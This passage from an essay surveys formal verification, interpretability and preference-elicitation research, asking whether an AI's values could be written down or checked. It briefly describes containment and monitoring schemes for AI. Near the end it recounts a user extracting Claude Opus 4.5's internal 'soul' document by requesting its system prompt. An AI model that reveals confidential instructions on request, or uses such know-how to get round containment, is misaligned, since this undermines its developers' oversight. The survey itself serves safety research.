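They expect that powerful systems built this way will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. They think networks learn better than other programs, because training can improve the weights in small steps, but have no special advantage after training. Ordinary code could then do the same job just as well. So far the evidence comes from toy cases. For example, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that converted a small network into provably correct code for addition. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform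 machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee safety. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated. But a property could hold and have no proof short enough for anyone to find. Even with a proof, the guarantee would apply only to the computer and surroundings as the proof describes them.

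Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro and Tegmark, describe a broader family of methods called Guaranteed Safe AI. These methods have three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. The guarantee could be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI itself can remain an unreadable network, as long as the verifier can check what it does.

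The paper ranks possible specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which covers "all things that humans might want, in all contexts". A superintelligence that wrote out all its values would need its own version of level 7. Level 4 is a logical formula in which neural networks connect terms such as "harm" to states of the world, which would again leave part of the values in weights.

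Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep doing more. A system can fully satisfy "no reading below 18.5 degrees" but not "as many paper clips as possible". An AI's values may well include open-ended aims like the second, and proving that a system never violates a limit is different from proving that it pursues an aim well.

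### How much of the world can a proof cover?

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Its examples include the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

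He expects the same limits for AI. He argues that precisely predicting how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. The heating proof already works this way, since it assumes only that the room loses at most half a degree. Similarly, one could refuse to manufacture any virus with a protein that might get it into a human cell, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they disagree.

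This seems a good answer for heating systems and electricity grids, where an overcautious rule does little harm, but it is less convincing for systems that have to deal with people. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone would build a cautious but correct model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The reply excludes chatbots, on the grounds that natural language is too open a domain. It also limits the approach to AIs that can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles, and the approach is meant to contain such an AI, not to shape its goals. A superintelligence that wants to carry its values into a new design is outside those limits.

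The rebuilt system might have much better science than people do. That could help with the world model, but it could also undermine old proofs. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant the next time physics is revised. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest adding a requirement that the system stay within conditions where current theories are known to hold.

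They also give a formula that accounts for possible errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A winter contains about 5,800 half-hourly heating decisions. With ε at one in 10,000, the confidence for the whole winter is only 56%, and raising it above 99% requires an ε of about one in a million. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models with measurable errors and refine those models as they go, but this is still mostly a research plan.

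Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach just moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage when people can check the assumptions against something, such as a measurement of how fast a room cools. Checking a specification against a network's values is harder, since it seems to require having read those values already.

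### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs about real software took an enormous amount of human work. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort that produced seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, as gargantuan. AI has made proof-writing much easier, and even scores that are now old show the improvement. In 2020, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a Metamath test, and two years later a system from Meta proved 82.6%. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that language models went from 26% to 63% within a year on another benchmark, miniF2F.

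The largest test of whether this carries over to working software is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), programme director Nora Ammann writes that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building general tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Eight new projects will share £22 million to find out whether AI can help write proofs at the scale of production-grade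 software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

AI is well suited to this work because a proof checker gives it immediate and reliable feedback. It can make thousands of failed attempts, losing only computing time, and learn from the proofs that succeed. If progress continues, AI could greatly reduce the work of the implementation step by producing a program and its proof from a formal specification.

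Extraction has no comparable checker. Software can confirm that a draft specification is grammatical and perhaps that it doesn't contradict itself, but it can't compare the draft with values that nobody has read. For safety in general, Dickson finds good evidence that AI helps with proving, but much less that it helps with modelling and specification. Ammann expects that as proofs become plentiful, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, and that people will need better tools to examine those.

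Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI help with that too, by generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ. In the earlier wood-stove example, before the family bought the stove, AI could have generated the case of the warm room on a freezing evening. Running the old network on that case would show which rule it follows there, but not whether the specification should keep that rule.

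## Can trained networks be rewritten as readable programs?

Researchers have extracted readable formulas, code and decision trees from several small trained networks. They mostly chose tasks with known right answers, which made it easier to check whether they had understood the network.

### A network that adds on a circle

One of the best-understood examples is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, and on a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 70 gives 17. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models, and their distinctive part is attention, which moves information between positions in the input. This one had a single layer with four attention heads, 512 neurons and about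 227,000 weights in total.

The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but still got most of the others wrong. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. It had found a general method, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was:

1. The network turns the first number, a, into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for the second number, b. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so adding one to a moves it k marks around a circle with 113 marks.
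2. It combines these values using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several circles because a wrong answer can score almost as well as the right one on a single circle. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 lands one mark short of a whole number of turns and scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer is nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that circles with a higher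 k have sharper peaks, but also more of them.

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing parts of the network with it. Simple formulas, each using a single value of k, approximated 433 of the 512 neurons well, and substituting them for those neurons left the accuracy unchanged. Replacing the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines reduced the error on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse.

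The readable version is therefore slightly better at addition than the network, but it isn't an exact copy, because the five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Discarding the other 5% is safe for addition because the right answers are known. If the program were meant to capture the network's values, someone would have to decide whether the remainder was noise or a preference.

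The method also appears in other networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for addition modulo 113, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric mechanism in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

Networks that multiply at first seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a much less readable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' choice of mathematical tools. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 51 modulo 113. Sorting the numbers by exponent shows that the network is again adding on a circle. A network that looks unreadable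 may therefore become readable once someone finds the right way to describe it.

### Two methods for the same sum

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer added angles, a method they call the Clock. A second network, with its attention held constant, also got every sum right but used a method nobody had described before.

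This method, called the Pizza, also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, that is, which slice of the pizza it is in.

This method works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network makes up for this by combining circles with different spacings. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

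The Clock's score for an answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the second network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Both networks answered every question correctly, so no one could have found the difference from their answers alone.

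The method a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention, and many networks learned neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis.

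*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the variants share a single abstract algorithm. If so, new networks would be easier to understand, but a faithful rewrite would still need the details of each network. For example, the Pizza network's outputs are less confident for some sums than for others, and a description that covered both methods would leave this out.

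### From networks to Python

Reverse-engineering the network that adds modulo 113 took a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for very small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. Their program, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that can learn a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network does, sorts the memory states into clusters and looks for short formulas that take the network from one state to the next. Finally, it writes these formulas as Python code.

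When the task was to add two binary numbers, the network's memory states formed four clusters. MIPS interpreted these as two binary digits, one to write down and one to carry. The resulting program adds column by column. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program is correct for all binary numbers, including those the network was never trained on.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 of the 62 by writing programs from examples. MIPS could add binary numbers but not numbers in bases three to seven, and it couldn't extract a program for finding the largest number in a list. It sometimes failed because the network's memory states were too noisy to sort. Other networks stored continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot convert into whole numbers or binary digits.

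A program counted as a solution only if it was always right, so the 32 successful conversions lost no accuracy. MIPS found no solution for the other 30 networks. MIPS could also choose which network to convert, an advantage an AI converting itself would lack. In 16 of the tasks the network's memory was a single number, and the largest memory held 81 numbers.

Some of the programs MIPS produced were hard to follow. For example, one network added up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification step, the extracted code set its first variable to 198 and contained lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190". With it, the code stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs are valid Python and do the same thing, but a reader can tell what the code is for only from the simplified version.

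### Game players as decision trees

Another approach ignores the weights and copies the network's behaviour into a more readable form. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this with VIPER, a program that produces decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ball is to the left of some point, and the answers lead to an action.

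VIPER lets a decision tree play the game and records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches. It then trains a new tree on all the situations recorded so far, giving more weight to those where a mistake would lower the score more, and repeats. For the video game Pong, this produced a 769-node tree that won every point, as the original network did. An older method needed 7,967 nodes to play as well. The tree's task was easier than the network's, because it received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, while the network worked from the screen image.

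The tree was much easier to check. Bastani and colleagues tried to calculate how far the readings could change before the player chose a different move. The calculation took under three seconds for the tree in each of five situations. For a comparable neural network, a leading verification tool took between 12 seconds and almost 11 minutes in four of the situations, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

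They also trained a network on a simpler version of Pong and extracted a tree with just 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found a case in which it could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake.

Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding a question at the top, then proved that it never loses. They could do this because their standard, that the ball must not get past the paddle, didn't depend on the network.

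On a harder task, controlling a simulated running animal called the half-cheetah, the extracted tree scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. The tree had 9,757 nodes, which is a lot for anyone to read, and later work has criticised VIPER on this point. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always look up the rules behind a move but can't work through a deep tree's calculations themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents acting together.

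### How much does an explanation prove?

An explanation of a network can sound convincing but omit something important. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured the quality of explanations by using them in proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with roughly 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

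The networks use a simple method. They pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, so the largest number in the list gets most of the attention, and then they copy whatever they attend to. A proof of the networks' accuracy can use this explanation to avoid checking all 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs, including these three:

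| Proof method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its main parts and check each | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the parts do | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is incomplete. Every part of a network contains small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. In practice they mostly don't matter. For example, the order of the four numbers slightly affects the calculation, but removing that effect left the accuracy practically unchanged. But Gross and colleagues found that worst-case errors can quickly build up from one part to the next, until the proof guarantees nothing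 useful.

This would be a serious problem for a superintelligence that wanted to prove that its readable version behaved like the old network. It could not check every input to a large network, and the short proof loses almost 30 percentage points even on a network with 8,300 weights. A better explanation would lose less, and Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards explanations for being both accurate and simple.

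### Language models built to be readable

All these networks were built for narrow tasks. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported results for small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models that were less tangled to begin with, rather than trying to untangle an ordinary one. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

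The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text that began with a double quotation mark should end with a double or a single one. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining part, called a circuit, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

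The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and its method is close to what a programmer would write. Near the start of the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

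Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested, so that the model can close them with the right number of brackets. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. They found this kind of case by reading the circuit, whereas in the heating example it took a wood stove to reveal one.

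The researchers picked tasks that looked simple, and each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day to analyze. The third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly readable. In more complicated circuits, a single node often still has several functions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both for training and for use. Better software could narrow this gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also haven't managed to keep the models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. These results don't yet support the earlier commenter's hope that sparse networks would run faster, and the more efficient rebuilt system in *AI 2027* would require a very different technique.

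Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, connected by "bridges" that translate one model's internal activity into the other's. In the sparse model, they found the signal for the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. Translating this change into the dense model made it much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

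These early results come from a dense model with only four layers. But bridges could be more useful to an AI with opaque values than training a new sparse model, because they start from the network that already exists. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of situations, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. This is still only a proposal, but it would come closer to reading values than anything described so far.

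Other researchers have built transformers to be readable. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 model designed to make its neurons more likely to activate one at a time, and 2023 work by Dan Friedman and others that trained transformers to form circuits resembling programs in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. Results for ordinary models are more mixed. Researchers have traced circuits in commercial language models, but they have to analyse one prompt at a time to get clean results, and they can't fully explain why the models' attention goes where it does. Another method produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

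Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They also consider that more capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description. If so, even a perfect translation of a frontier model into code might be too long for people to understand, although a superintelligence could presumably understand a much longer program.

### More than one right explanation

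When researchers find an explanation that fits a network perfectly, others may fit just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

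Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual ways of explaining a network. The first is to find a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, then work out what its neurons mean. Many different parts passed this test, and each had several valid interpretations. The second is to start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To check a match, a researcher changes an intermediate result in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the neurons and compares the outputs. The team tried only two algorithms for computing exclusive or (XOR). Both matched perfectly, each in several places.

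The Clock and the Pizza were different methods in different networks, and researchers could tell them apart just by examining the networks' internals. In this case, several incompatible explanations of a single network remained after researchers examined its internals, and all of them met the field's standards.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. If an explanation is meant to help predict or control a network, any explanation that does so may be good enough. All the candidates for the exclusive-or network give the same answers for its four possible inputs, so a programmer could replace the network with any of them.

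The choice of description matters when the replacement has to handle a new situation. Suppose one reader describes a two-input network as checking that exactly one input is true, and another describes it as checking that an odd number are true. For two inputs, these rules are the same. But if a successor has three inputs and all are true, the first rule gives "no" and the second gives "yes". Similarly, two descriptions of an AI's values that are equally good today could lead to very different successors.

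It's unclear how far this result applies to large networks. Exclusive or is a very simple task, and a richer one would give researchers more ways to rule out wrong explanations. But a larger network has many more parts, and too many possible interpretations for anyone to list. Méloux and colleagues suggest using stricter criteria or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Either would help, but neither guarantees a unique explanation.

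### How far has this research got?

Current research is in the first of the four stages that *AI 2027* imagines, which run from experiments on tiny networks to an AI that converts itself. Researchers have good theories of some tiny networks and can turn a few of them into code automatically. The second stage is a readable and more efficient equivalent of GPT-2. The sparse language models are a step towards it, but people can read only small parts of them, and they are far less efficient than the networks they would replace. Nobody has yet converted a language model of any useful size into a readable program, though progress could speed up because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research.

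In all these experiments, the researchers also chose the network's task and then recovered how the network did it. Nanda and colleagues knew that their network added numbers before they found out that it used circles, and Bastani and colleagues knew that their network's goal was to keep the ball in play. When an AI's values are unknown, researchers would have to find out what it is trying to do, which none of these studies attempted.

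## Can a network's values be written down from its choices and words?

Nobody can yet read a language model's values from its weights, but its choices are easy to record. Enough recorded choices might let us write a specification of those values, and so might the model's own statements.

### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen. In some, the model receives a kayak or $10, and in others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

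A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the result for each pair is a percentage. To turn percentages into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of an outcome varies a little each time the question comes up. It follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely it varies. The chance that the model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

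The square root is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

Suppose a model picks the discovery of a new species over a kayak 84% of the time. Their average utilities must then differ by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, which is √2, or about 1.41, if σ is 1 for each outcome. If the model also picks the kayak over $10 in 84% of cases, with the same σ, the new species is 2.83 above the $10. That is two standard deviations, so the model should pick the new species over the money 98% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, these utilities are wrong. Researchers check a fit by predicting choices they left out when they calculated the utilities.

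Utilities fit the choices of more capable models better. These models had firmer preferences, and in the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities fairly well from the models' internal activity, using a linear formula. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is far better than chance, but the utilities still fail to explain many answers.

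For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, to a model's utilities for saving N lives there. Comparing the curves gives an exchange rate between lives in different countries. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. A specification based on its words would therefore differ from one based on its choices.

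### Order, wording and context

The most obvious objection is that the answers depend on how the researchers ask. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was option A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. The model chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000. Counting the inconsistent answers as 50–50 also made the utilities better at predicting other choices. This is a good reply to the objection in cases like the car, but a copy that matched the network in every situation would also have to reproduce its tendency to answer "A".

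The researchers also translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, added typos, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long passages of unrelated code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

However, these variations don't establish how the model interprets the question. The question is about "observations", so a model could be judging which piece of news is better. News that an American has recovered from malaria also reveals that an American had malaria, which is unusual and might be a sign of an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the same news about a Nigerian without valuing the American's life any less.

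One critic reran part of the experiment with wording that explicitly said the group the model didn't choose would die. The preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. Letting the models reason before they answered also brought the exchange rates much closer to one. The first author replied that the team had meant the question to be about news, so the new wording described different states of the world. The first author agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, but still thought their utilities were meaningful.

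Tests based on moral dilemmas have similar problems. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) concludes that single-prompt tests are unreliable. All four models in the study gave almost entirely utilitarian answers to some versions of the trolley problem, but other versions produced refusals and indecision.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models choose between outcomes, either with no task or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad order of the 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a model with no task valued one life in some region as much as four in another, a shift of that size would change the four to about ten or 1.6.

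The same study also asked the models to compare countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, against 15 of 60 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee consistent values across tasks.

### One ranking or several?

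Even when the wording and order stay the same, a single ranking may not fit a model's choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compare a language model to an electorate. Suppose a model follows three rankings equally often: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its choices form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent.

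They tested seven models on four tasks, including deciding whom a runaway car should sacrifice. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly preferred to sacrifice the woman.

Their statistical test also checks for a weaker kind of inconsistency. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. All seven models violated this rule significantly on every task. But the rule holds only if the noise is the same for every item, and Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. Suppose A is always worth 2 and B always 1, while C is worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of 10. A then beats B every time but beats C only 58% of the time, without a second ranking. Such utilities can explain some of the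 violations, but not a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

For the runaway car, the number of rankings that best explained the choices ranged from one for Google's Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with about 2.6 for humans. Several rankings can be a sign of confusion rather than of competing values. It also took almost five to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people, a question with a right answer. The models were also fairly small, while the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues reported was for the largest models they tested.

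Numerical answers have the same problem. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would make a swap fair. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that a single utility function couldn't faithfully summarise such answers. However, these were estimates of another person's preferences, not the model's own.

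### Do the utilities guide behaviour?

The main result of *Utility Engineering* has held up in some later tests. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) again found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, using choices between real-world tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back.

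They then used the utilities as incentives. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two entries without knowing which was which.

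The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. They did worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, winning 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

The utilities may describe only how a model answers questionnaires. Or the preferences may be real, but training may also have taught the model to do equally good work whoever benefits. In either case, a successor that acted on the fitted utilities would behave differently from the original, because it would try harder for the outcomes it ranked highly.

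### A short list of principles

A table of 500 utilities doesn't explain why a model prefers one outcome to another. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the reasons and write them in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, a language model uses a list of principles to decide which of two texts is better, and those judgements help train another model. The inverse method starts with the judgements and works back to a list:

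1. A language model sees two texts and which of them the annotator chose, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often it gives the original choice.
4. The principles with the most right answers, after subtracting the wrong ones, make up the final list.

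Success is measured by how many of the original choices a language model can reproduce from the list alone. Findeis and colleagues tested this on people's choices between chatbot answers, using 65 pairs to write the list and another 65 to test it. GPT-4o did about as well with the list as without it, but this reveals little about the list because GPT-4o already shared most of these preferences.

So they reversed all the choices, as if people had preferred the worse answers. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without a list, and with 66% when given a list drawn from the reversed data. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for writing the list and 324 for testing it, the figures were 34% and 61%.

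Guessing would match 50% of the choices, so the lists captured some information about them, but they missed more than a third. The much shorter instruction "choose the opposite of what you would normally choose" would have done better if followed perfectly. GPT-4o without a list agreed with 27% of the reversed choices, so doing the opposite would have matched 73%. However, that instruction relies entirely on preferences already in GPT-4o's weights, and the list is meant to state those preferences.

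How well a list works also depends on the model reading it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance at reproducing the choices when Findeis and colleagues gave it the lists that GPT-4o had written for the reversed data. Claude models did better, though not as well as GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues call their lists a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the data, so a different list might have reproduced the choices equally well. The data in this test came from people, but the method could use an AI's choices instead.

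### The document in Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, Richard Weiss asked Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 for its system prompt, the instructions a company places before a conversation. Models often invent parts of these instructions, but Claude's responses several times included a section called "soul_overview", which seemed unusually specific and looked like a ready-made specification. Weiss regenerated the text ten times and, as Willison (2025) quotes him, found no difference except one missing parenthesis.

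According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025), the text was about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. It described Claude's character and ethics, and told Claude to think of itself as a "genuinely novel entity". Futurism quoted Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirming that the text was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it". According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide*, she also cautioned that such extractions are largely faithful but may not be perfectly accurate.

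In January 2026, Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution and gave up nearly all rights over its use. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that it is more than 35,000 tokens long, two and a half times the length of the text Weiss recovered. Anthropic was still revising the document in December, so we can't tell from the difference in length how much Weiss missed.

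Claude had memorised a description of the values Anthropic wanted it to have, which is different from the values it ended up with. If training on the document had taught Claude to recite it without changing anything else, Weiss would have recovered the same text. Accurate recitation is therefore no evidence that Claude acts as the document describes.

The document is still a better guess at Claude's values than a text picked at random, since Anthropic trained the model to fit it. It also shows how an AI's attempt to write down its own values could go wrong. The easiest text for it to produce might be its makers' description of it, which would come out detailed and the same every time. Askell could check the recovered text against Anthropic's original, but nobody has an original of the model's values.

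### Five models trained on one specification

A better test of whether a document describes a model is to see what the model does when the document's principles conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set two of the values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

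This produced more than 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them, and Claude 4 Opus scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, which the company trains to follow its published Model Spec. After removing similar scenarios, Zhang and colleagues still had 26,295 in which these five strongly disagreed with one another. They designed the scenarios to be difficult, so such disagreements are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. Some of the disagreements may come from differences in ability or training rather than from the Model Spec.

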